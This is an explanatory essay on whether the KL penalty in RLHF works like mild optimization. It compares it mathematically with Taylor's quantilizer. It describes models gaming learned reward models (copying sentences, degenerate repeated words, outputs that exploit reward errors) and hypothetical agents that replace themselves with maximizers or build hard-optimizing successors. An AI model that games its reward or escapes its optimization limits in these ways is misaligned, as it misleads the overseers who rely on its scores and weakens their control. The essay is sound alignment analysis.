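# Is the KL Penalty in RLHF a Form of Mild Optimization?

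## What are the KL penalty and mild optimization, and why compare them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. Developers collect the judgments, fit a scoring model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behavior drifts from that of the model they started with. They measure this drift with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT at its release and describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to control the training, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

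Mild optimization comes from a different literature, theoretical work on AI safety, where it means building systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. The most relevant proposal is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which, like the KL penalty, limits how far an optimizer may move from behavior that people already trust. Because of this resemblance, people in AI safety discussions sometimes say that RLHF has contained something like mild optimization all along. This claim can mean several things, some of which may be true and others false.

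### From human judgments to a proxy reward

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input is called a policy, so a language model is a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI, treated GPT-2 this way. For example, given a news article, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each summary it could write.

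The usual RLHF pipeline has three steps. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses until it reliably answers questions and follows instructions. Next, they gather human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that takes an input and an output and returns a single number. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, showed labelers four outputs for the same input, asked which was best, and fitted the reward model so that the chosen output tended to get the highest number. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and the rest less likely. Developers now also use other kinds of training, notably reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a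 check such as a unit test or comparison with a known answer.

The last step increases a proxy reward. The computation never uses the true reward, meaning what people actually want from the output, and Lambert calls the signal it does use "at best a proxy objective." Errors enter in two places.

One gap is between what people want and what they pick. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer on 60,000 human comparisons, and their labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time. But the model had become a "smart copier" that copied whole sentences from the post. The team suggests that copying is easy to check, so labelers in a hurry could reward it. The judgments were also noisy. When members of the team rated outputs for the sentiment and Reddit tasks, they agreed on the best of four only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent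 for guessing.

The other is between what people pick and what the reward model predicts. A reward model learns from a limited sample of text from a particular policy. In the simplest version of the Ziegler experiments, people rated only text from the original model. Once training has changed the policy a good deal, the reward model must score text unlike anything in its training data, and nobody has checked whether its scores still predict what people would pick.

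### The penalized objective

This is where the penalty comes in. Write $\pi$ for the policy in training, $\pi_0$ for the reference policy, which is the model that developers hold it close to (usually the supervised fine-tuned one), and $r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward of output $y$ on input $x$. Training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

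The first term is the expected proxy reward, which is the average score of the new policy's outputs. The second is the KL divergence from the reference policy, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$ that the developers set. When $\beta$ is zero, only the score matters. As $\beta$ grows, the best policy moves closer to the reference.

KL divergence is an average of log likelihood ratios. Take an output from the new policy, ask how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the reference policy, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average of this number over everything the new policy writes is the divergence:

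$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose the reference policy has two possible answers to a question, a plain one with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, and training makes the two equally likely. The flattering answer is now five times as probable as before, and the plain answer is 0.56 times as probable. The divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or about 0.51 nats.

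Now suppose the proxy reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for the plain answer, an error that hurried labelers might well introduce into a reward model. The table shows the penalized scores of four policies under a strong and a weak penalty.

| Chance of flattery | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
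| 50% | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 1.76 | 0.90 | −0.86 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 1.00 | −1.30 | 0.77 |

At β = 1, the reference policy scores higher than the other three, and the best possible policy flatters about 23 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, the best possible policy flatters almost always. Both columns use the same formula, so knowing that a training run includes a KL penalty tells you little about how much the penalty restrains it.

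The order of the two policies in the formula matters too, because the formula averages over the new policy's outputs. Giving up an output that the reference policy favored adds no penalty in itself. The penalty comes from producing outputs that the reference policy would seldom have produced, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes it as a penalty on raising the probability of responses that were unlikely before. The penalty is infinite for an output with zero probability under the reference policy. Otherwise, it grows slowly as the output becomes less likely under that policy. Always producing an output that the reference policy produces one time in ten gives a penalty of 2.3 nats, and always producing one that it produces one time in a million gives 13.8 nats.

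The divergence is a sum over every possible text, which no one can compute, so developers estimate it from samples. They generate an output with the new policy, compute its log-probability under both models, and subtract β times the difference from the output's reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, after rescaling the reward to have a variance of 1 on the original model's text. For some other experiments they set a target divergence instead, because runs with the same β could end up with very different divergences. A controller then adjusted β by at most 2 percent at each update to keep the divergence near the target. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text. At 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times more probable under the new policy than under the reference policy.

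### What hard optimization does to a flawed score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. With a learned reward, this happens mostly through selection. Each output's score can be treated as its true worth plus an error. Among a few ordinary outputs, the errors are small and the highest scorer is probably good. But the highest scorer in a vast space of outputs tends to be one with an enormous error, because that is the easiest way to get an extreme score.

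In the Ziegler experiments on style, the policy added 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were more than 10¹¹² possible continuations. People had compared about 20,000 of them.

One of the team's tests illustrates the result clearly. They replaced human judges with a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that rates how positive a product review sounds, and they trained the policy to maximize its score with no KL penalty. One prompt was a passage of fiction about a woman thinking of how much a man had given her. The original model continued sensibly that she "had no idea how to release that gift." The trained model's continuation included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Words like "instantly" and "easily" are presumably common in positive product reviews, and the classifier's training had not required it to give low scores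 to text that was not English prose.

Optimizing a proxy reward can raise the true reward before lowering it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) trained summarizers against one reward model to different degrees. A little optimization produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimization, predicted quality kept rising but people's preference for the summaries fell. The most heavily optimized policy wrote misspelled, ranting fragments and repeated the same phrases in summaries of different Reddit posts. Over-optimization means optimizing past the point where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

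### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

Safety theorists had worried about the same failure in the abstract, with far more powerful systems in mind. The standard illustration is an AI whose task is to paint one car pink, from *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a hard optimizer has reason to go on forever, because some further step can always make it slightly more certain that the car is pink. In the extreme case, it fills galaxies with pink cars. The entry lists about a dozen other names for the idea, including "regularized optimization", which is suggestive because machine-learning engineers also call the KL penalty regularization. In a short definition on the forum LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020) describe mild optimization as a way to soften the effects of Goodhart's law.

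A quantilizer is one design for such an agent. Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprints, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market and indifferent to whether it causes a crash. A maximizer takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, even if that action causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q$ at one tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as probable as in the base distribution, and Taylor proved that this also caps the expected harm. A trading scheme that hardly any person would think of stays improbable,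 however much money it would make.

RLHF has a similar structure. A language model trained on human writing is, roughly, a distribution over what a person might write, so the reference policy can serve as Taylor's base distribution and the proxy reward as the utility function. Each method shifts probability toward outputs with high scores while penalizing or preventing large departures from the trusted starting point. Both address the worry that the score is wrong somewhere and that a strong optimizer will find the error. The visible difference is that a quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can increase, while the KL penalty applies to the average log-ratio between the new policy and the reference.

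### Three claims under one remark

The claim that the KL penalty is a form of mild optimization may be formal, functional or historical. The next sections cover the three versions in that order.

The formal claim is that a KL-penalized policy and a quantilizer are the same kind of mathematical object, or closely related ones. We can largely settle this claim with algebra, by defining a quantilizer precisely, deriving the policy that the penalized objective favors, and comparing the two.

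The functional claim is that the penalty gives the protection expected of a quantilizer. A similar form isn't enough to establish this, as the choice of β in the flattery example already suggests. In the Ziegler project, a coding bug made one training run pursue the opposite of what the labelers had rewarded, while the KL term still held the policy near natural language. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The run continued while the team slept, and the finished model wrote only sexually explicit text, in coherent prose, however innocent the prompt. One bug that completely inverted the reward doesn't show how well the penalty works in normal use, but it does show that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping it harmless. There is also a theoretical dispute. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper on KL regularization as a defense against Goodhart's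 law, argues that the defense can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential.

The historical claim is that RLHF's developers took the idea from the safety literature and did not say so. The other two claims can't establish this, since two groups can arrive at the same formula independently or take it from a shared earlier source. But the groups were close enough that borrowing is possible. Ziegler and colleagues presented their work as a step forward for both AI safety and capability. One purpose they gave for the penalty was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and that purpose could have come from a paper on mild optimization.

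## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and what else does mild optimization require?

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on details that "pick from the top fraction" leaves out, so any comparison with the KL penalty needs the exact definition.

### The definition

A quantilizer needs a set of possible actions, a base distribution that gives each action a probability, and a utility function. Write $\pi_0(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$, since the base distribution plays the same part as the reference policy in RLHF, and $U(a)$ for the action's expected utility. The agent sorts the actions from best to worst and works down the list, adding up base probabilities until the total reaches $q$. It then picks at random among the actions it has counted, in proportion to their base probabilities:

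$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } U(a) > M_q \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } U(a) = M_q \\ 0 & \text{if } U(a) < M_q \end{cases}$$

The threshold $M_q$ is the lowest utility level such that actions with higher utility have a combined base probability of at most $q$. If several actions tie at the threshold, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives this closed form.

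This example uses Taylor's stock-market agent with invented numbers. Human traders choose among five actions with the base probabilities below, and the agent's utility is profit in thousands of dollars.

| Action | Base probability | Profit | Probability with q = 0.1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 0.500 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick stocks from the news | 0.300 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
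| Research companies in depth | 0.150 | 8 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| Make one large bet | 0.049 | 12 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Rig trades in a way that crashes the market | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 | 10 |

A maximizer crashes the market every time. The 0.1-quantilizer does so one time in a hundred, which is ten times as often as the human traders. With $q = 1$ the quantilizer copies the traders, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions that traders sometimes take.

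When $q$ isn't too small, an approximate quantilizer is easy to build. For $q = 0.1$, one can draw a thousand actions from the base distribution, score them, and choose one of the best hundred at random.

### Taylor's theorem and its proof

Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does and that the utility function leaves out. Taylor requires only that it is never negative. A policy $\pi$ satisfies her conservative cost constraint if, for every such function,

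$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

The policy's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of sampling actions directly from the base distribution. This bound holds even if the harm function $c$ is unknown.

The constraint, which covers every possible kind of harm, is equivalent to capping each action's likelihood ratio at $1/q$.

The cap is sufficient. If $\pi(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action, then multiplying both sides by $c(a)$, which is nonnegative, and summing over all actions gives the constraint.

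The cap is also necessary. Suppose a policy exceeds it at some action $a^*$, so that $\pi(a^*) > \pi_0(a^*)/q$. If $\pi_0(a^*) > 0$, let the harm function equal $1/\pi_0(a^*)$ at $a^*$ and zero everywhere else. The expected harm is then 1 under the base distribution and $\pi(a^*)/\pi_0(a^*)$ under the policy, which is more than $1/q$, so the constraint fails. If $\pi_0(a^*) = 0$, any harm function that is positive only at $a^*$ breaks the constraint, because the expected harm is zero under the base distribution and positive under the policy.

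Under the cap, each action can receive probability at most $\pi_0(a)/q$. The policy with the highest expected utility gives the best action its full allowance, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other policy gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its allowance, so moving probability from the worse action to the better one would raise expected utility. The allowances add up to 1 when the base probabilities of the chosen actions add up to $q$, so this policy is exactly the quantilizer. According to MIRI's summary of the result, the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of its base distribution, and no other strategy that meets the same cost limit does better.

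If $c$ is 1 for every catastrophic action and 0 for the rest, the theorem implies that a quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times as likely to cause a catastrophe as the base distribution is. This is strong protection against things that people almost never do, but not against common faults. The reference policy in the earlier example flattered the user one time in ten, and the proxy reward favored flattery. A 0.1-quantilizer built on that policy would flatter every time without breaking its guarantee.

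### The quantilizer as the best answer to an adversary

In January 2016, Taylor also interpreted the theorem as a defense against Goodhart's law. Suppose an action's true utility is $V(a)$ and the agent has only an estimate, $U(a)$. The designers don't know where the estimate is wrong, but they know that its average error under the base distribution is at most $k$. An adversary then places the errors where they will hurt the agent most, within that limit.

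The adversary gains nothing by making an action better than its estimate, so every error is an overestimate, and the overestimates act as the hidden harm. The cheapest place to put them is on an action that the agent takes much more often than the base distribution does. An overestimate of $k/\pi_0(a)$ on a single action uses up the whole error budget, and it costs the agent $k$ times that action's likelihood ratio. The worst case for a policy $\pi$ is therefore

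$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;-\; k \cdot \max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Among all policies with the same largest likelihood ratio, a quantilizer has the highest expected utility. So the policy with the best worst case is always a quantilizer, for some value of $q$. Taylor added the option of doing nothing, which is better when even that quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result.

In the stock-market example, if a crash causes 1,000 units of harm and the other actions cause none, the human traders cause 1 unit of harm on average, so $k = 1$.

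| q | Chance of a crash | Expected profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the traders) | 0.1% | 5.7 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.4 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 20.8 | 100 | −79.2 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

An adversary with the same budget couldn't do more damage than this, because the crash is already at the cap in every row. A little optimization beats pure imitation here, and the best value of $q$ is 0.5. As $q$ falls below 0.5, the estimated profit keeps rising while the true result falls sharply.

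*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses the bound to choose $q$. The method is to estimate the average error under a trusted distribution, decide how much expected error is acceptable, and divide the first number by the second. Demski and Garrabrant also point out a danger. Raising the acceptable risk, which lowers $q$, appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The table shows why this is a danger, since anyone who watched only the profit column would have a reason to lower $q$ at every step.

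### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, which has to be safe and also contain good solutions. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, calls this the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the top 1 percent should be likely to solve the task, and a random action from the whole distribution should still be safe. For hard tasks these demands conflict. If only one human attempt in a million would succeed, $q$ has to be near one millionth, and the theorem then allows up to a million times the base distribution's expected harm. Sampling also takes a lot of computation at that point, so the agent would need some form of search instead of drawing and ranking samples. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than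 a design anyone could build.

RLHF does at least answer one of the questions Demski and Garrabrant ask, because the reference policy serves as the trusted distribution. Whether the proxy reward's average error is small under that policy still has to be measured.

Ordinary behavior may also be less safe than it looks. Small actions can have large and distant consequences, and a person can't tell whether they will be good or bad. The good and bad consequences roughly cancel out, so ordinary behavior is fine on average. But Taylor's constraint counts only the harm, which may be huge, and a quantilizer may multiply that harm without keeping the benefits that offset it in ordinary behavior. MIRI's summary lists this among the weaknesses that Taylor identified, along with poor behavior in repeated games, which is relevant to long outputs.

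In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilizing is the best strategy. He splits true performance into an explicit reward that the agent sees and an implicit reward that it doesn't. The agent also has human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution and have an average implicit reward of at least $-k$. The best strategy depends on how high and how low the implicit reward can go.

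- If it has an upper limit, so that actions may be far worse than they look but only somewhat better, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Taylor's theorem is the case where the limit is zero. With a limit of $c$, the most that the hidden part can cost rises from $k/q$ to $(k + (1-q)c)/q$. For $k = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, a limit of 5 raises it from 10 to 55.
- If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the explicit reward or copying the demonstrations. No single action can go very wrong, so there is little reason to spread the risk.
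- If it has no limit in either direction, only exact copying has any guarantee at all.

An example with two actions illustrates the last result. Suppose each action has a base probability of one half, and their hidden values are plus and minus a million. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But a policy that takes the bad action 51 percent of the time loses 20,000 on average, and larger hidden values make the loss as large as you like. This is the simplest case of the problem of ordinary actions with extreme consequences. Under Carey's conditions, the case for quantilizers therefore depends on the proxy's errors in the task being mainly overestimates. That is plausible for a reward model under heavy optimization, because selection favors outputs whose scores are too high, but much less plausible for an agent acting freely in the world.

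Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a deliberately poor proxy reward. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which an agent can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalized. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the top-scoring fraction of between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations.

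In all three environments, an ordinary reinforcement learner got a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it. At hopping, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was also much better than plain imitation, while those with larger $q$ were about level with it. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, because the hidden penalty there could never be positive, but quantilizing didn't help most there. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and they learned from samples of human play without access to the true base distribution, so the results are better evidence about whether the method is practical than about the theorem.

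### What mild optimization asks for beyond the bound

Taylor's theorem concerns the harm from a single choice, while mild optimization concerns how hard a system optimizes overall. Taylor and colleagues noted that many systems of their time were mild only because they were weak, and that this mildness would become less reliable as capabilities grew.

Satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough, fails as a remedy in two ways, depending on where one puts the threshold for "good enough". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes both in Arbital's entry on mild optimization. One version puts the threshold in the utility function, so that one pink car is worth 1 and further cars add nothing. The hard optimizer in the pink-car example still doesn't stop, because it can always make success slightly more certain.

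The other version puts the limit in the decision rule, so that any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 will do. This rule allows mild plans but doesn't exclude extreme ones, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. Taylor and colleagues describe a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would pass. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing, acknowledged this flaw.

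The problem is worse for an agent that can rewrite its own code or write other programs, because replacing itself with a maximizer is usually an acceptable way to reach a good enough result. A satisficer lacks what Yudkowsky calls reflective stability. A design is reflectively stable if an agent built that way would keep the design when it could change it. A satisficer would accept another satisficer as its successor, but it would also accept a maximizer. The same problem comes up in small decisions, because at many points in a computation it is just as easy to take the highest-ranked option as to take a random good one.

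Yudkowsky asks for mildness that persists through self-modification and covers whatever the agent builds. An agent that creates a second, hard-optimizing AI has not optimized mildly, even if creating it took little effort, and neither has an agent that lets powerful optimizers form inside itself. Creating an equally mild helper could be acceptable. He also wants the degree of mildness to be adjustable and to stay where the designers set it. These properties wouldn't make a system safe by themselves, because a plan that takes very little effort could still have enormous side effects, so he separately requires low impact.

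Quantilizers seemed to make progress here because they choose at random from a range of actions and never raise any action's probability above the cap. Suppose one person in 10,000 would hand a given task to a maximizer. A 0.01-quantilizer based on human behavior would then do so at most one time in a hundred. According to MIRI's summary, the advantage over satisficing is that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. Yudkowsky considered this the key idea in Taylor's proposal, though he didn't think quantilization was exactly the right design. For example, if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer would tend to fall short of them.

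Demski and Garrabrant disagree about stability, writing that a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds other agents. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the cap does limit how often a quantilizer hands its task to a maximizer, but only if doing so is rare in the base distribution. The design does not penalize a successor for being a maximizer. Building one would probably score well on the utility function, which would put that action in the top fraction, so the quantilizer would raise its probability as far as the cap allows. If the base distribution came from people who routinely give their work to powerful automated optimizers, the protection would mostly disappear.

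Taylor and colleagues also suggested trying to build systems that don't try to modify themselves or outsource computation. Designers could then tune a system's capabilities until it did well enough, without worrying that it would acquire more. Training with a KL penalty partly fits this description. The developers choose β and run the updates, so the model can't remove the penalty during training. But a trained model may write and run programs, and one of these could search as hard as it can for the highest score. The penalty applies to that program as it does to any other output, so it makes the program less likely only to the extent that the reference policy would seldom have written it.

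## How close is a KL-penalized policy to a quantilizer?

Formally, a KL-penalized policy partly resembles a quantilizer. Both maximize the proxy reward subject to a limit on distance from the reference policy, but the quantilizer limits the largest likelihood ratio, while the KL penalty limits the average log-ratio. This difference matters little for common outputs but a lot for rare outputs with very high scores.

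### The policy that the penalty favors

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Multiply each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This reweighting is exponential tilting. To see why nothing beats it, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. Substitute that into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$, and the reference policy cancels out:

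$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the tilted policy $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this identity to argue that KL-penalized training aims at a particular distribution, and that the reward is only one of the things that define it.

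In the flattery example at β = 1, the formula multiplies flattery's reference probability of 0.1 by e, which gives 0.272. Dividing by the new total of 1.172 gives the best policy's probability of flattery, 23 percent.

Under tilting, an output's likelihood ratio is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so it grows exponentially with the reward. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so once an output is in the top fraction, a higher score doesn't make it any more probable.

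### Two limits on the same problem

Fixing a target divergence instead of β doesn't change the form of the answer. As Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, points out, the policy with the highest reward among those within a given KL divergence is again a tilted policy, with β set so that the limit is just reached. Both designs therefore maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ under a limit:

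$$\text{quantilizer:}\quad \max_y \, \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le \log\frac{1}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{KL penalty:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] \le K$$

The resemblance also holds when the limits are replaced by penalties. Taylor's objective for the worst case against an adversary subtracts $k$ times the largest likelihood ratio, while the RLHF objective subtracts β times the average log-ratio.

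A $q$-quantilizer makes no output more than $1/q$ times as probable as the base distribution does. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is the average log probability ratio, so it is at most $\log(1/q)$ nats, or 2.30 nats for $q = 0.1$. A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio for individual outputs, because a policy with a divergence of 2.30 nats may make some outputs hundreds of times more probable, as long as others bring the average down.

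In Mroueh's version, the limit also applies to an average over prompts, so the policy can stay close to the reference on most prompts and move very far from it on a few where the reward model gives some output an unusually high score. A quantilizer's cap applies to each prompt separately.

The two limits belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order $a$ is

$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{a-1} \log \sum_y \pi_0(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{a}$$

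As $a$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order $a$ becomes the KL divergence, and as $a$ grows without limit, it becomes the log of the largest likelihood ratio. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, prove that it never falls as the order rises. They also show that it is the same at every order for a distribution shaped like a quantilizer, which drops some outputs and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same number. So a quantilizer that reaches a given divergence limit at one order reaches it at every order, while other policies can be close to the reference at order 1 and very far from it at higher orders.

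The same pair of problems comes up in financial risk. The analyst imagines an adversary who reweights future scenarios to maximize the expected loss. If no scenario may become more than $1/q$ times as likely, the resulting loss is conditional value-at-risk, a standard risk measure. If the adversary may instead move the distribution by up to $\log(1/q)$ nats of KL divergence, the result is entropic value-at-risk, a newer measure. When the proxy reward replaces the loss, the adversary's choice is a quantilizer under the first limit and a tilted policy under the second.

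*Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) defines both measures and states a known ordering between them. The paper works with low rewards instead of large losses, so the signs are reversed here, but the result carries over. A KL limit of $\log(1/q)$ always allows at least as much proxy reward as a cap of $1/q$. Whether that is an advantage depends on how far the proxy can be trusted.

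### An example with rare exploits

Suppose a reference policy gives three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have probability 0.900 and a proxy reward of 0, and good answers have probability 0.099 and a reward of 1. Exploits, which are answers that fool the reward model, have probability 0.001 and a reward of 10. The table compares four ways of optimizing against this reward model.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | KL (nats) | Largest likelihood ratio | Average proxy reward |
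|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.30 | 10 | 1.09 |
| Best policy with an order-2 limit of 2.30 | 22% | 71% | 7% | 1.39 | 70 | 1.41 |
| Exponential tilting, β = 1.49 | 47% | 10% | 43% | 2.30 | 429 | 4.39 |
| Best-of-10 | 35% | 64% | 1% | 0.89 | 10 | 0.74 |

The quantilizer and the tilted policy have the same KL divergence, but the tilted policy chooses exploits 43 times as often. If exploits have zero true reward, the average true reward equals the share of good answers. The quantilizer raises this average from 0.10 to 0.99. Tilting leaves it at 0.10, about its value before training, while the average proxy reward is 40 times higher.

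This happens because the KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the policy's answers. Each exploit from the tilted policy has a log-ratio of about 6.1 nats, far above the limit. But the policy still gives ordinary answers 47 percent of the time, about half as often as the reference policy does, and each of these has a log-ratio of −0.65, which partly offsets the exploits in the average. A cap on the largest ratio applies to each answer separately, so ordinary answers can't offset an exploit.

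The order-2 row is a middle case. A limit at that order restricts the average likelihood ratio rather than the average of its logarithm, so extreme ratios count for much more. This limit cuts exploits from 43 percent to 7 percent. Designers who want something between a quantilizer and the KL penalty could choose an intermediate order.

Even if exploits scored only 2 instead of 10, a tilted policy with a divergence of 2.30 nats would still choose them about 26 percent of the time. Raising their score to 20 doesn't affect the quantilizer or best-of-10, since the ranking stays the same. The tilted policy would then choose exploits 99.8 percent of the time if β stayed at 1.49, but about 43 percent of the time if the divergence were held at 2.30 nats. This is one reason to prefer a target divergence when the scale of the rewards is uncertain.

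A policy with a small divergence can also choose exploits more often than a quantilizer does. At β = 3, the tilted policy has a divergence of only 0.07 nats, but it chooses exploits 2.6 percent of the time, compared with a lower rate for the 0.1-quantilizer. The tilted policy's rate rises to 12 percent at β = 2 and 95 percent at β = 1.

Some implementations of the KL penalty are even less like a quantilizer's cap. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a common practice of clipping each sample's log-ratio to control the noise from rare outputs with extreme ratios. It finds that clipping reduces sampling noise but changes the objective in a way that more data doesn't correct. In the example, a policy that always gives an exploit has a penalized score of −0.3 when β is 1.49. If the penalty counts log-ratios only up to 3 nats, the score becomes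 5.5. Past the clipping point, making an output more probable adds nothing to its penalty, which is nearly the opposite of a quantilizer's limit on how much more probable an output can become.

The two designs nearly coincide when the reward has only two values, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. Every passing output has the same likelihood ratio, which can't exceed $1/p$ if the reference policy passes with probability $p$. The tilted policy is exactly a mixture of the reference policy and a quantilizer with $q = p$, and a lower β puts more weight on the quantilizer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses such scores, so the formal claim is strongest there, at least when the training includes the penalty.

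### Best-of-n is nearer to a quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one reference sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, so, if no two outputs tie,

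$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The cap follows because, for any numbers $a \ge b$ between 0 and 1, $a^n - b^n$ equals $(a-b)$ times a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1. Here $a - b$ is the reference probability of $y$, so $\pi^{(n)}(y) \le n\,\pi_0(y)$. Intuitively, an output can be selected only if it is sampled, and it has only $n$ chances to be sampled.

Best-of-n therefore satisfies Taylor's cost constraint with $q = 1/n$ for any reward model. In the example, a set of ten samples contains an exploit about 1 percent of the time, so best-of-10 selects exploits about as often as the 0.1-quantilizer does.

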